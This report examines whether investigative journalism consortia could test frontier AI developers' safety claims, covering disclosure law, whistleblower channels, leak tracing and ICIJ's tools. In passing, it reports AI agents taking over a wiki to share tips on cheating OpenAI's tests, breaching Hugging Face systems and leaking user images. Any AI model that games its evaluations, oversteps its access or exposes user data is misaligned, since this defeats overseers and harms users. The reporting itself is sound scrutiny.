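# Investigative journalism consortia as outside checks on AI developers' safety claims

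## What AI developers claim about safety, and what a journalism consortium does

An investigative journalism consortium is a group of news organisations that share evidence from an investigation and publish their findings at an agreed time. The best-known case is the Panama Papers of 2016. An anonymous source gave the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung 11.5 million files from the offshore law firm Mossack Fonseca. The newspaper passed them to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), a non-profit network, and more than 100 media partners spent a year working through them, according to ICIJ. Reporters have since used the method to investigate banks and surveillance firms. It is still unclear whether it could also test AI companies' safety claims, but the question is pressing because outsiders can check so little of what the companies say.

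This report covers frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A safety claim is a developer's public statement about its models' risks, the tests it ran, the safeguards it keeps or the incidents it has had.

### What the developers publish

AI developers make most of their safety claims in safety frameworks, system cards and incident notices. A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which risks to test for and what to do when a model crosses a threshold. A system card comes out with a particular model and describes the tests, or evaluations, and their results. An incident notice reports something that went wrong.

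AI developers' safety frameworks are easy to find, but it is hard to hold the companies to them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere lowest at 8, and the median was 18. The choice of criteria partly explains the low scores, since nuclear operators have had decades to write their rules. The wording is a bigger problem for outsiders, because companies attach phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" to the most serious steps, including a pause in development, and a reader often cannot tell what would break the commitment. Stelling and colleagues also graded only what the companies had written, which may differ from what they do.

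The developer chooses the tests for a system card and decides which results to publish. Third-party technical evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, sometimes take part, but the developer decides what access they get.

Incident notices depend most of all on the company's willingness to speak. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had taken over a largely dormant German programming wiki and used it as a message board for tips on cheating in tests OpenAI was giving them. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after the Reuters story, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, counted more than 15,000 edits by the agents.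 It could do this only because the wiki was public, since outsiders could not have seen messages on a company server.

Two months earlier, OpenAI had itself disclosed a worse incident. During an internal evaluation, its agents had broken into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to examine the breach. It set the terms, which limited them to roughly one week of events and a few days on site. The review did not cover a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Fortune that such groups have to stay in the company's good graces to keep their access.

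On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing misalignment, meaning cases where an AI system does not follow human intentions. It came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Nine days later OpenAI announced that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026) reported that the company declined to say whether the images identified real people or when the agents had posted them. Such notices give the public information it would not otherwise have, but the company decides how much to disclose.

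### Four kinds of safety claim

AI developers' safety claims fall roughly into four kinds: conduct, events, measurement and argument. A reporter would have to obtain different evidence to show that each kind is false.

A conduct claim describes what the company did or does, such as "we tested before release". *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that OpenAI made one when it described its handling of the Hugging Face breach as a traditional security-incident response. Insiders have disputed claims about testing. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times in 2025 that the company had cut safety evaluations from months to days and had run some tests on earlier versions of a model than the one it released. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, lists the case in its catalogue *Anonymous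 Sources*. If those people are right, a developer could truthfully say "we tested before release" and still mislead. Schedules, test logs and internal messages would settle most such disputes.

An event claim is about whether something happened, such as "we had no such incident". After the wiki story, OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees to keep quiet. One genuine email could disprove a denial like that, but documents alone could not fully confirm it, since people also apply pressure in conversation.

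Measurement claims report a test result, typically "the model scored below the threshold". OpenAI published an unwelcome result for its model Astra: evaluations had found a substantial decline in how much the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, can reveal about misbehaviour. Files could show that someone changed a number or left out a bad run, but they may not settle the technical question of whether the test measured the right thing. The tested model may also differ from the released one. Anonymous Meta engineers said in 2025 that the company had submitted a specially optimised version of Llama 4, not the public one, to benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). Those benchmarks measured ability, not safety, but the same substitution would also invalidate a safety test.

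The last kind, argument, draws a conclusion, such as that the risk is acceptable. Its formal version is a safety case, which Stelling and colleagues define as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. A safety case may rest on the model lacking dangerous abilities, on safeguards that would hold even if it had them, or on the model being unlikely to attempt harm. A less formal example is OpenAI's defence of its silence about the wiki. The company classed the episode as misalignment similar to cases it had already shared, and said the field had no clear standard for reporting such things. A reporter could confirm every fact about the wiki and still disagree with the company about whether the public should have heard of it sooner. Although leaked files cannot refute a judgement, they can show that the company's own staff thought one of its premises was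 false.

### The legal standard in California

Some of these claims now carry legal weight. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, 2025). The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and places the heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. It can do this in a system card. The company may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text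 for five years.

The act also bars any frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they comply with their own frameworks. The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or grave crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

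The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Legislators added this exception while amending the bill, and they lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly. The penalty applies only to large developers, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. The exception probably protects argument claims best, since a company can reasonably believe a risk is acceptable and still be wrong. It also makes internal documents valuable, because they can show what the company knew when it made a statement.

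Much of what went wrong in 2026 lies outside the act. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover events like the wiki takeover. When an incident does qualify, the developer reports it to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the report is exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will issue a yearly summary, anonymised and aggregated. Europe has a similar arrangement: under the EU code of practice that OpenAI signed, The Next Web pointed out, incident reports go to the AI Office and national authorities. The public does not receive them. (SB 53 has whistleblower rules as well, which are a separate matter.)

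### How a consortium forms

A consortium often begins when a reporter has more material than one newsroom can read. The Panama Papers reached ICIJ because two of its members at Süddeutsche Zeitung, Bastian Obermayer and Frederik Obermaier, chose to share them. The newest large example, Inside Deutsche Bank, appeared in November 2026. Whistleblowers copied internal files from the bank and passed them through lawyers to Indian journalist Josy Joseph and South African journalist Khadija Sharife, who shared them with more than 230 journalists at over 50 outlets, according to Ogunlesi's *The Leak* (2026). The leak contained 15.6 million documents and the investigation took a year, according to GIJN's *How a Global South-Led Reporting Collective Broke the ‘Inside Deutsche Bank’ Mega-Leak* (2026). A project can also start without a leak, when an editor or a member of a network proposes a subject.

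Joseph and Sharife led their own project, but several standing organisations do this work. ICIJ is the best known, with more than 290 journalists in 105 countries. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP, 2025) reported more than 70 member outlets and regional partners, a budget of $13 million and a document-search system, Aleph, that over 20,000 journalists use. Forbidden Stories continues the work of reporters who can no longer investigate and forms a new consortium for each case. It counts 130 participating outlets since 2017. Lighthouse Reports is a small newsroom that leads investigations with outside partners and employs data scientists. Its 2025 location-tracking investigation involved more than 70 journalists from 14 outlets, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

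ICIJ chooses partners partly on trust. It looks for a record in investigative work, an employer that will support slow reporting, and people willing to share. For its first big offshore project, it approached members at a conference in Kyiv in late 2011 without explaining the details, and started with ten of them. It then invited the rest of the membership and made a Romanian reporting centre its hub for Eastern Europe. ICIJ (2013) acknowledged that the data were very difficult to understand, that some media organisations turned the story down, and that some reporters who signed on found nothing to write. Gerard Ryle, ICIJ's director, told Poynter (2021) that he had learned to approach reporters before their bosses, because a reporter who wants the story will argue for it inside the organisation.

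Once they join, partners accept two main rules. They hold their stories until a shared publication date (an embargo), and they upload their findings to an internal database as they go. Michael Hudson, an ICIJ editor, described these rules in Axios' *How hundreds of journalists kept the Pandora Papers a secret* (2021). The second rule is harder for reporters, since they must share good discoveries with people who would normally be rivals. ICIJ doesn't charge outlets for the findings, and its data staff index the files and train partners to read them.

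Each newsroom keeps control over what it prints. *Handbook Editorial Coordination* (2026), a guide to cross-border projects by the Montenegrin group MANS, leaves editorial standards, legal review and security procedures to the participating newsrooms. The newsrooms on the Deutsche Bank project also made their own editorial decisions. The raw files generally stay inside the group. ICIJ has a long-standing policy of not giving them to governments, and the Deutsche Bank team will not put its data online, though journalists and researchers can apply for access. Sources can still give the files to governments themselves. The Deutsche Bank whistleblowers also gave the data to American and British authorities, their lawyer told reporters.

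### How near anyone has come to such a project on AI

According to the public record as of early December 2026, no consortium has published an investigation based on leaked files about a frontier developer's AI models. One could already be under way, since the Pandora Papers partners worked for more than two years before they published.

The consortium project closest in subject to AI safety claims is Big Tech's Invisible Hand, which began publishing in November 2025. The Brazilian newsroom Agência Pública led it with CLIP, a Latin American centre for investigative journalism based in Colombia, and 15 other news organisations. Nilsson (2025), in *Why we joined a global probe*, described about three dozen journalists from 15 countries planning it in Bogotá. The journalists identified almost 3,000 lobbying actions by technology companies before congresses and governments. The companies included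 Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, but the project examined how they influence laws, not whether their models are safe.

The closest precedent in form is from 2021, when CNN, Fox Business and other outlets jointly reviewed leaked Facebook documents and agreed on a publication date. Varnham O'Regan and Di Stefano, in *New Facebook Storm Nears*, compared the arrangement to the Panama Papers. Facebook's parent, now called Meta, has since become a frontier AI developer, but the documents concerned its social network.

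Reporting on the developers' AI business has mostly come from single newsrooms. The Intercept (2026), with help from a legal group, obtained more than 400 pages on the US military's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. AIWI lists sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which anonymous insiders took what it classes as AI safety concerns to outlets such as Reuters, the Washington Post and The Information. Its category is broad and includes a story about data-centre financing. The largest document AIWI describes is a Meta policy on chatbot behaviour, which at about 200 pages is short enough for one newsroom to read without help.

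## How insiders reach reporters, and how companies identify them

A consortium investigation of an AI developer would probably begin with one employee contacting one reporter. The employee needs to avoid leaving a trail, because the company may later try to identify the source. Secure messaging tools can hide the conversation from someone watching the network, but most of the danger to a source comes from records those tools don't affect, such as which files the employee opened at work.

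### Contacting a newsroom

The simplest route is an encrypted message. For *CoverDrop White Paper*, Hugenroth, Cutler and colleagues (2025) interviewed five Guardian editors and reporters, who preferred to meet sources in person and favoured the messaging app Signal for digital contact. Signal conceals what people write, but Tobitt (2026) pointed out in *Guardian source messaging tech bringing in 'much higher quality' of tips* that an observer may still be able to tell that someone is in touch with a journalist.

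Many newsrooms also run SecureDrop, an open-source system for anonymous submissions that the non-profit Freedom of the Press Foundation maintains. The source opens the newsroom's submission page in Tor Browser, which hides where a connection comes from, and uploads a file. A server on the newsroom's premises encrypts the file, and a reporter downloads it and opens it on an offline computer. The software does not record the source's IP address or browser, and keeps only the date and time of the latest message.

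Each newsroom that uses SecureDrop owns its server, so anyone with a legal order for the data has to serve it on the newsroom, which can then contest it. If an outside company ran one server for several newsrooms, it might receive such an order without their knowing, so SecureDrop does not allow organisations to share a system. A consortium therefore cannot use SecureDrop as a common inbox. The source has to pick one newsroom, which then brings in the others.

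SecureDrop is slow. At the Guardian, reporters have no direct access to it, so a small technical team passes messages between them and their sources. SecureDrop also requires Tor, which can arouse suspicion if an employer is monitoring the source's computer.

In 2025 the Guardian added a channel to its news app for sources to message reporters, based on the CoverDrop design. Every copy of the app regularly sends encrypted dummy messages. A source's message replaces the next dummy, and the two look the same to an observer. The app had about a million daily users in September 2025, so the few who are sources are hard to pick out. The channel carries only text, with delays of up to an hour, and reporters usually move promising sources to Signal or a phone call. The Guardian told Press Gazette that the tips were far better than those from any other platform, but would not give examples in case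 they identified someone.

A reporter who hears a claim about a company usually needs to confirm that the source works there, and Hugenroth and colleagues found it unusual for a source to stay completely anonymous to the reporter as an investigation went on.

### Intermediaries and escrows

Some employees want advice before they talk to the press. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) runs a service for them. According to AIWI's *Third Opinion*, an insider submits a question through a Tor-based tool, helps to choose independent experts and then questions them anonymously. The insider need not reveal confidential information. This could help an AI engineer who sees a worrying test result but doesn't know how unusual it is. AIWI also refers people to organisations such as The Signals Network, which helps whistleblowers with legal and psychological support.

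Psst, a non-profit founded in 2024, tries to solve what its co-founder Jennifer Gibson calls the "first mover problem". Several employees may share a worry but never find out about each other, because nobody wants to speak first. In January 2025 Psst opened an online "safe" for people in technology and government. A user selects an employer and a subject from menus, then either speaks to a lawyer at once or leaves the information there. Psst's lawyers look for matching deposits, and put two people in touch only if both agree, according to TIME.

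This arrangement is a form of escrow, in which an intermediary holds a disclosure until others report the same thing. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) gives a precise rule for when to release reports. Each person sets a threshold, the smallest number of matching reports (their own included) at which they are willing to be revealed. The escrow releases a group of matching reports only if the group is at least as large as every threshold in it.

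Suppose three people file matching reports with thresholds of 2, 3 and 5. The escrow releases nothing, because the first two people are too small a group for the one who asked for three, and all three together are too few for the one who asked for five. If a fourth person files with a threshold of 3, the escrow can release the reports with thresholds of 2, 3 and 3, while the report with a threshold of 5 stays sealed.

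Project Callisto, a system for reporting sexual assault at American universities, always uses a threshold of two accusers. Arun and colleagues argued that someone accusing an employer may need a much higher threshold, perhaps 50 people, because one or two allies give little protection against dismissal. AI safety teams are often much too small to meet a threshold that high. OpenAI's Mission Alignment team had seven members before the company disbanded it, and xAI's safety organisation had two or three people for most of 2025, according to the insiders' accounts that AIWI collected.

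A company could also probe an escrow by filing a fake report against itself to find out whether a real one exists. The design by Arun and colleagues ties each report to a verified identity and reveals it along with the others, so the prober risks exposure. That deters only people who fear the law or bad publicity. One of Psst's lawyers can decrypt the deposits in its safe, and an opponent could sue to obtain the key.

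Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab (ASML) has built prototypes with Psst that would reduce this dependence on one keyholder. They split each encrypted report into fragments stored on independent servers, which release the fragments only when enough reports share the same company name and issue type. The match is crude, since two people who both choose "AI safety" may have seen different things. ASML also built ways to prove employment without giving a name. In one, the employee uses a work address to email a harmless-looking grocery list containing a unique code, and the email's cryptographic signature confirms that the address is real.

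There is little evidence so far about how well matching works. According to GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*, Psst received roughly 100 requests for support in its first year, including 55 through a test version of the safe, and Gibson reported at least one match. Most people wanted to talk to a lawyer straight away.

Gibson also said that insiders now tend to hold smaller pieces of a story. Mark MacGann, the source of the Uber Files, brought a Guardian reporter two suitcases of drives, phones and papers in 2022. He told a webinar that surveillance of employees has since made such a handover impossible. If he is right, a consortium working on AI may have to assemble its evidence from many small disclosures instead of one huge leak.

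### How many AI insiders have gone to the press

AIWI has made the most systematic attempt to count such cases. The 16 anonymous safety cases already mentioned come from a larger set of 30 that it selected and tracked between March 2025 and February 2026. Its published collection has only six cases with named whistleblowers, though these span a much longer period.

AIWI searched for all known whistleblowing cases at leading AI and technology companies and found more than 70. For its collection, it kept only those about AI safety or the frontier companies. It worked from public material such as news articles and congressional records, and did not ask the companies to corroborate anything.

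AIWI's list includes only stories that reached the public, so it omits insiders who approached a reporter and got no story, or who decided to keep quiet. Some sources were not AI company staff. The account of xAI's Pentagon contract, for example, came from a former Pentagon official. AIWI's summary also gives slightly different totals from its list, with six cases attributed to OpenAI and five to xAI, while the list contains seven for OpenAI and six for xAI.

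Still, the list shows that AI insiders do reach reporters, in numbers ranging from one to more than 30. They mostly talk, and only about a third of the entries mention internal documents, which consortia have usually worked from.

### How companies trace a leak

A company whose secrets appear in the news can start looking for the source in its access logs, which record who opened, printed or copied a file. The search can be quick, as it was for Reality Winner, a contractor at a US intelligence agency. In May 2017 Winner printed a classified report and mailed it to a news outlet. The outlet gave the agency a copy while preparing its story, and creases in the pages suggested that someone had printed the report and carried it out of the building. In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Garrick (2017) wrote that six people had printed the report and that only Winner's desk computer showed email contact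 with the outlet.

Winner's email asked for a podcast transcript, as BuzzFeed News' *A Federal Government Contractor Has Been Charged With Leaking To The Intercept* reported, and had nothing to do with the leak. A reporter had also asked another contractor to help verify the document and mentioned that it was postmarked Augusta, Georgia. The contractor told the agency. Reporters normally check documents with their owner or an outside expert, but here doing so gave investigators both the document and a location.

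Private firms also trace leaks. After journalists revealed tax rulings that the accountancy firm PwC had obtained for clients in Luxembourg, PwC found that an auditor had copied 45,000 pages the day before he left. A second internal inquiry identified Raphaël Halet, who had given a journalist 16 documents, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023). ICIJ posted those documents online in November 2014 as part of its LuxLeaks project. PwC dismissed Halet the following month.

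Companies can trace a leak by marking copies of a document before sharing it. The company gives each recipient a slightly different version, such as one with a changed word or an invisible pattern, and records who received which. If a newsroom publishes the file, the company can use the mark to find whose copy it was. Retyping the text removes invisible patterns but keeps the changed words, so paraphrasing is safer than quoting.

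Investigators can also start from a published story and search internal files for the same information. In February 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI had built a custom version of ChatGPT for such searches. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the security team feeds articles about the company's internal affairs into the tool, which has access to internal documents and to employees' emails and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the tool finds files or channels containing the published information, shows who had access to them and suggests possible sources. *Source*, Palazzolo's original report for The Information, described the tool as cross-referencing articles with access logs.

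The report relies on one unnamed person, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. It is also not known what makes this version of ChatGPT special. The Decoder saw a clue in an internal AI agent whose design OpenAI engineers had recently presented. Employees can ask the agent for complex data analysis in plain language, and it can draw on Slack messages and Google Docs. The task needs no scientific advance, since a person with the same permissions could search the same files. But a language model makes it practical to check every article, and it can match a paraphrase to its original, which a search for exact words would miss.

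Even a simple comparison of logs can be powerful. The following example is illustrative and its numbers are invented. A firm has 5,000 employees, and a newsroom publishes three of its internal documents. The logs show that 300 people opened the first, 120 the second and 40 the third. Those are 6 per cent, 2.4 per cent and 0.8 per cent of the staff. If opening one document had no bearing on opening another, the expected number of innocent employees who opened all three would be:

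5,000 × 0.06 × 0.024 × 0.008 ≈ 0.06

The log for the first document leaves 300 suspects. Comparing it with the second log cuts the expected overlap to about seven people, and adding the third cuts it to well below one. If exactly one name appears in all three logs, the company has strong reason to suspect that person.

In practice, access is not independent, because people on the same team read the same files, attend the same meetings and receive the same links. Suppose every member of a 30-person safety team had opened all three documents for work, and one of them was the source. The overlap would then contain at least 29 innocent people, roughly 500 times the number the simple calculation predicts. A company that ignored this could accuse the wrong person. The source may not be in the logs at all, having photographed a colleague's screen or received a forwarded copy.

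### What small teams mean for publication

Shared access gives a source some cover, but little if the team is small. The Panama Papers, by contrast, came from a source known only as "John Doe" at a firm where many people would have handled any given client's file over the years. The leak contained 2.6 terabytes of files (Suarez, *Panama Papers*) and covered decades of the law firm's business, more than any employee would have read in the normal course of work. Bulk copying may leave its own trace, as it did at PwC, but once someone has copied millions of files, publishing one more of them gives the firm little evidence of who did it.

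An AI safety claim may depend on a recent test that only a handful of people ran. If seven people saw the result and a story quotes it, the company has seven suspects. If the story also quotes a second document, perhaps only two or three of them had seen both. Staff who deal with outsiders are even easier to suspect. Koch (2026) reports in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had been a contact for an outside evaluator.

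A consortium with leaked files that could identify their source would often have to publish much less than it had. It could favour documents that circulated widely, or use a sensitive file privately to guide interviews with former staff and report only what several people confirmed. It could also leave out exact figures and dates. Each of these choices makes the story harder for readers to check. The problem would be worst for stories about a developer's test results, because the files that could disprove the developer's claims tend to be seen by the fewest people inside the company.

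An insider is harder to protect when many newsrooms report the same story, because the company can combine details from all their articles. One newsroom that prints an extra date or quotation can expose a source the others were careful to protect. Newsrooms normally decide for themselves what to print, so the partners in a consortium would need to agree beforehand on which details none of them will publish.

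## How hundreds of reporters share leaked files in secret

Leaked files usually reach one newsroom first, and its partners then need a way to read them. ICIJ keeps the files on servers it controls and lets reporters search them through a website. Giving every reporter a copy would be simpler, but a single stolen copy would expose all the files. ICIJ developed this system over about a decade, as each big leak outgrew its existing tools.

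### From a Washington office to Datashare

ICIJ had no proper technology team when it started on Offshore Leaks, the 2.5 million files behind its first big offshore stories in 2013. Reporters had to search the files on a computer in the United States with a commercial program called Nuix, according to Romera in *Pandora Papers*. They phoned ICIJ's Washington office or flew there to get the records on their countries, ICIJ (2021) recalled. In December 2012, as dozens of new reporters joined, a British programmer built an online search system, Interdata, in less than two weeks. Team members could use it to download copies of the files, ICIJ explained. They also tried encrypting their email with PGP but gave it up because they found it complex and unreliable, according to The Irish Times' *Making sense of 260 gigbytes of data*.

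The Panama Papers took up ten times as much disk space. Pierre Romera, ICIJ's chief technology officer, told Computer Weekly that Nuix was obviously not a good fit, so ICIJ's new data team built a search engine from free software. Reporters used it through Blacklight, a search page that many libraries use for their catalogues. They discussed their findings on a private forum, the Global I-Hub, which ICIJ had adapted from a program better suited to dating sites.

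ICIJ then wrote its own search platform, Datashare, and first used it officially in the Bribery Division investigation of 2019. ICIJ completed a major redesign of the platform in 2025 after two years of research with reporters, according to its *Ordinary Systems, Extraordinary Harm* (2026). Datashare is free, and ICIJ publishes instructions for running it entirely on a user's own computers, so a consortium investigating an AI company could use it without involving ICIJ.

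### How a leak becomes searchable

ICIJ scans incoming files for malware, stores them on an encrypted disk and runs them through a series of programs. Apache Tika extracts the text from emails, spreadsheets and PDFs. A scanned page is an image, so a second program, Tesseract, recognises the letters and turns them into text. A search engine then indexes which words appear in which documents. For the Panama Papers, ICIJ divided this work among some 35 servers. The Pandora Papers, at 2.9 terabytes, took about two weeks to upload and make searchable.

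ICIJ calculated that one person spending a minute on each of the 13.6 million documents in the Paradise Papers, its 2017 offshore leak, would need 26 years. Reporters instead use an index, where they can type in a name and find the documents that contain it. Batch search does this for a whole list, such as all the members of a parliament. Reporters suggested the feature during the Panama Papers investigation.

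Datashare also picks out names and addresses in the text (entity recognition), which helps reporters who don't yet know whom to look for. ICIJ later announced that it had connected Datashare to Neo4j, a database that stores people and companies as points and the relationships between them as lines. If one person owns shares in six companies, the graph shows this in one picture, even if the evidence is scattered over hundreds of documents.

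Reporters post their findings on the I-Hub, in groups organized by country or subject. There, someone in Estonia who understands one end of a deal can meet someone in Brazil who understands the other.

### Why the Panama Papers stayed secret

Nearly 400 journalists worked on the Panama Papers and kept the project secret for about a year. *When the Weakest Link is Strong* (McGregor, Watkins and colleagues, 2017) examines how they did it, drawing on a survey of 118 of the journalists (about a third of those from outside ICIJ) and interviews with four ICIJ staff members and the reporter who first received the files.

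Few of the journalists were security experts. Before the project, 47 per cent had never used PGP encryption and 45 per cent had never used two-factor login, which needs a temporary code as well as a password. ICIJ required two-factor login every time. It phased in PGP more slowly, and some reporters could use an easier encrypted email service instead until after publication. On a scale from 1 ("super easy") to 7 ("extremely hard"), the journalists rated the difficulty of the security rules at 3.13 on average, and 83 per cent called ICIJ's tools essential.

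McGregor and colleagues thought those answers were linked, because reporters wanted the documents and could get them only by following the rules. The Süddeutsche Zeitung team encrypted every message about the project, even those that only set a meeting time, so nobody had to decide which messages were sensitive. ICIJ members were responsible for the colleagues they brought in, and anyone careless risked being left out of the next investigation.

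Central storage also let ICIJ monitor how much each reporter downloaded and set limits, which it could not do when it gave out hard drives in earlier projects. But whoever runs the servers gains power over the other partners. The thesis *Cross-border Investigative Journalism*, by an Eastern European journalist who has helped to run such networks, examines how organisers controlled access in two major investigations and criticises the inequalities of power in these networks.

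The survey may make the rules look easier to follow than they were. ICIJ wrote and ran it, and two-thirds of the outside journalists did not take part, perhaps including those who struggled most. McGregor and colleagues also could not tell which of ICIJ's measures had made the project succeed, because they had no comparable project that failed.

ICIJ had some close calls. Before publication, it noticed strange requests coming from one partner's computer. The requests stopped when the partner changed machines, but ICIJ never learned the cause. After publication, a partner showed the system's secret web address on television, and ICIJ had to disconnect everyone and move the system. The interviewees described no systematic way of detecting stolen data, and McGregor and colleagues knew of no checks on whether reporters secured their own computers. The researchers therefore cautioned that a capable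 attacker could have broken in without ICIJ noticing. An attacker who only wanted to read the files would have had good reason to avoid detection.

### Searching a colleague's files without seeing them

A central server suits one huge leak. But if AI insiders tend to hold small pieces of a story, as Psst's Jennifer Gibson suggested, the evidence may be spread among reporters who don't know about each other. Researchers at the Swiss university EPFL worked with ICIJ on a system for this problem. *DatashareNetwork* (EdalatNejad, Lueks and colleagues, 2020) describes how one reporter could learn that another has matching documents while the search terms and the rest of the collection stay private.

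Suppose Ana knows the codename of an AI project and is looking for files on it, and Ben has some on his computer. Ben's software has already extracted the names from each of his documents and turned them into coded tags, using a secret number that never leaves his machine. It has posted the tags on a shared bulletin board under a pseudonym. Ana cannot read the tags, and without Ben's secret number she cannot make a tag for her codename and check whether it matches one of his.

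A technique called private set intersection gets round this. Ana's computer turns the codename into a number, x, by a public rule, and raises it to a secret power, c. It posts the result on the bulletin board. Ben's computer raises that number to his own secret power, s, and sends it back. Ana's computer then cancels out c:

x → x<sup>c</sup> → x<sup>cs</sup> → x<sup>s</sup>

Ana now has the number that Ben's computer would use to make tags for that codename, so she can check whether the codename is on his list. Ben has seen only x<sup>c</sup>, which does not reveal the codename. The computers work with remainders after division. This makes it easy to raise a number to a power but practically impossible to work out the power afterwards, if the numbers are large enough.

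For example, let x be 3, with every result replaced by its remainder after dividing by 23. Ana's secret power is 4 and Ben's is 5. Ana's computer calculates 3<sup>4</sup> = 81, which leaves 12, and sends 12 to Ben's. Ben's computer raises 12 to the fifth power, which leaves 18, and sends 18 back. Ana's computer then raises 18 to the third power, which in this arithmetic cancels out her 4, and gets 13. Ben would get the same number by raising 3 to his own secret power, because 3<sup>5</sup> = 243, which leaves 13.

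In the full design, each tag also includes a document number, so the same name produces different tags in different documents. This prevents anyone from comparing tags to see which documents have names in common. A search can contain up to ten keywords, and a document matches only if it has all of them.

The network also has to exclude outsiders without recording who searches for what. Each month ICIJ gives every member a limited number of single-use tokens. It signs each token without seeing it, a method called a blind signature, so it can't later tell which token belonged to Ana. Ben's computer answers only searches that carry a valid, unused token.

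Replies go to one-time mailboxes on a server. Ana's and Ben's computers each work out the mailbox address from their encryption keys and connect through Tor. If Ana finds a match, she can write to Ben without either of them giving a name. As in the Guardian's app, regular dummy messages hide the real ones. With 1,000 members each sending every other member four messages a day, a real message would wait about six hours on average. The network does not transfer documents. Ben decides himself whether to share them, because in a survey of 70 ICIJ members, 60 per cent said they would rather talk to a colleague before deciding.

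Some information still leaks. Ana learns how many of Ben's documents match and can see which of her keywords occur together. Someone with a list of 1,000 possible keywords could test them all against Ben's collection in 100 searches, though the token limit would slow this down. A company that took over one reporter's account could search for an internal codename and learn that someone in the network had files on that project. It could also get a reporter to add a document with an unusual combination of words, then search for those words to identify that reporter's collection, much as companies use marked copies to trace leaks. Writing style and the times people are online could also reveal who is in a conversation.

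It is unclear how much anyone has used DatashareNetwork. In August 2020 reporters were due to get it "soon", according to ICIJ's *‘Trust and technology’ at heart of latest collaborative journalism tool* (2020). By then the researchers had built a prototype of the search and login parts, but not the messaging. In a 2023 talk, also called *DatashareNetwork*, EdalatNejad, Lueks and colleagues listed lessons from deployment and described a start with tens of journalists and plans for about 300. They had tested the search on more than 30 journalists, who preferred it to a less private tool that could do more.

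There is little sign of the network after that. C4DT, an EPFL centre, lists its support for the project as inactive in *DatashareNetwork*, and the server software was still labelled "a work in progress" on PyPI's *Datashare Network Server* in late 2024. ICIJ's report on 2025 describes the new Datashare but does not mention the network. A small group may have tried it, but no published investigation is known to have depended on it.

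### What files from an AI company would change

ICIJ built its tools for files from offshore firms, such as emails, contracts and passport scans, which are full of names. The evidence about an AI safety claim would more likely be in code, test logs and records of what a model wrote. Datashare could index much of this, since it is text. Entity recognition would help less, because the important detail might be a setting in a configuration file rather than a name. With batch search, a reporter could upload the names of all the evaluations in a system card and find every log that mentions them. To repeat a test, the reporter would also need the right version of the model and computers to run it on.

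Some leaked files could be dangerous to copy. A leak might include ways around a model's safeguards, or a model's answers to test questions about weapons. It might also include the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which would let others run the model without the developer's controls. Giving 400 reporters access to such files would be reckless, whatever the partners decided to publish. A consortium could put ordinary emails on a shared server and keep the hazardous files on an offline computer that a few reporters travel to, much as reporters did at the start of Offshore Leaks.

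A consortium investigating AI developers could also face stronger attackers than ICIJ planned for in the Panama Papers. ICIJ designed its security then to guard against companies, criminals and politicians, but not governments, because they stood to recover unpaid tax. AI developers have governments as customers, including the US military, and a government could treat leaked weights or the results of hacking tests as a security matter. The developers also have considerable hacking ability, as the Hugging Face breach showed. That doesn't mean a developer would commit the crime of attacking a newsroom, but a consortium would be unwise to assume that it couldn't. ICIJ spent about $1.8 million on data and technology in 2025, out of total expenses of $6.3 million.

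Hosting the files would also be harder, because a consortium would have to check who owned its servers and what stake the owner had in the story. ICIJ kept the Panama Papers on Amazon's cloud, partly because it didn't expect attacks from governments and partly because Amazon promised to tell customers about official requests for their data. Amazon has since become a major investor in Anthropic, and Google both rents out servers and trains frontier models.

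### Using AI to read the files

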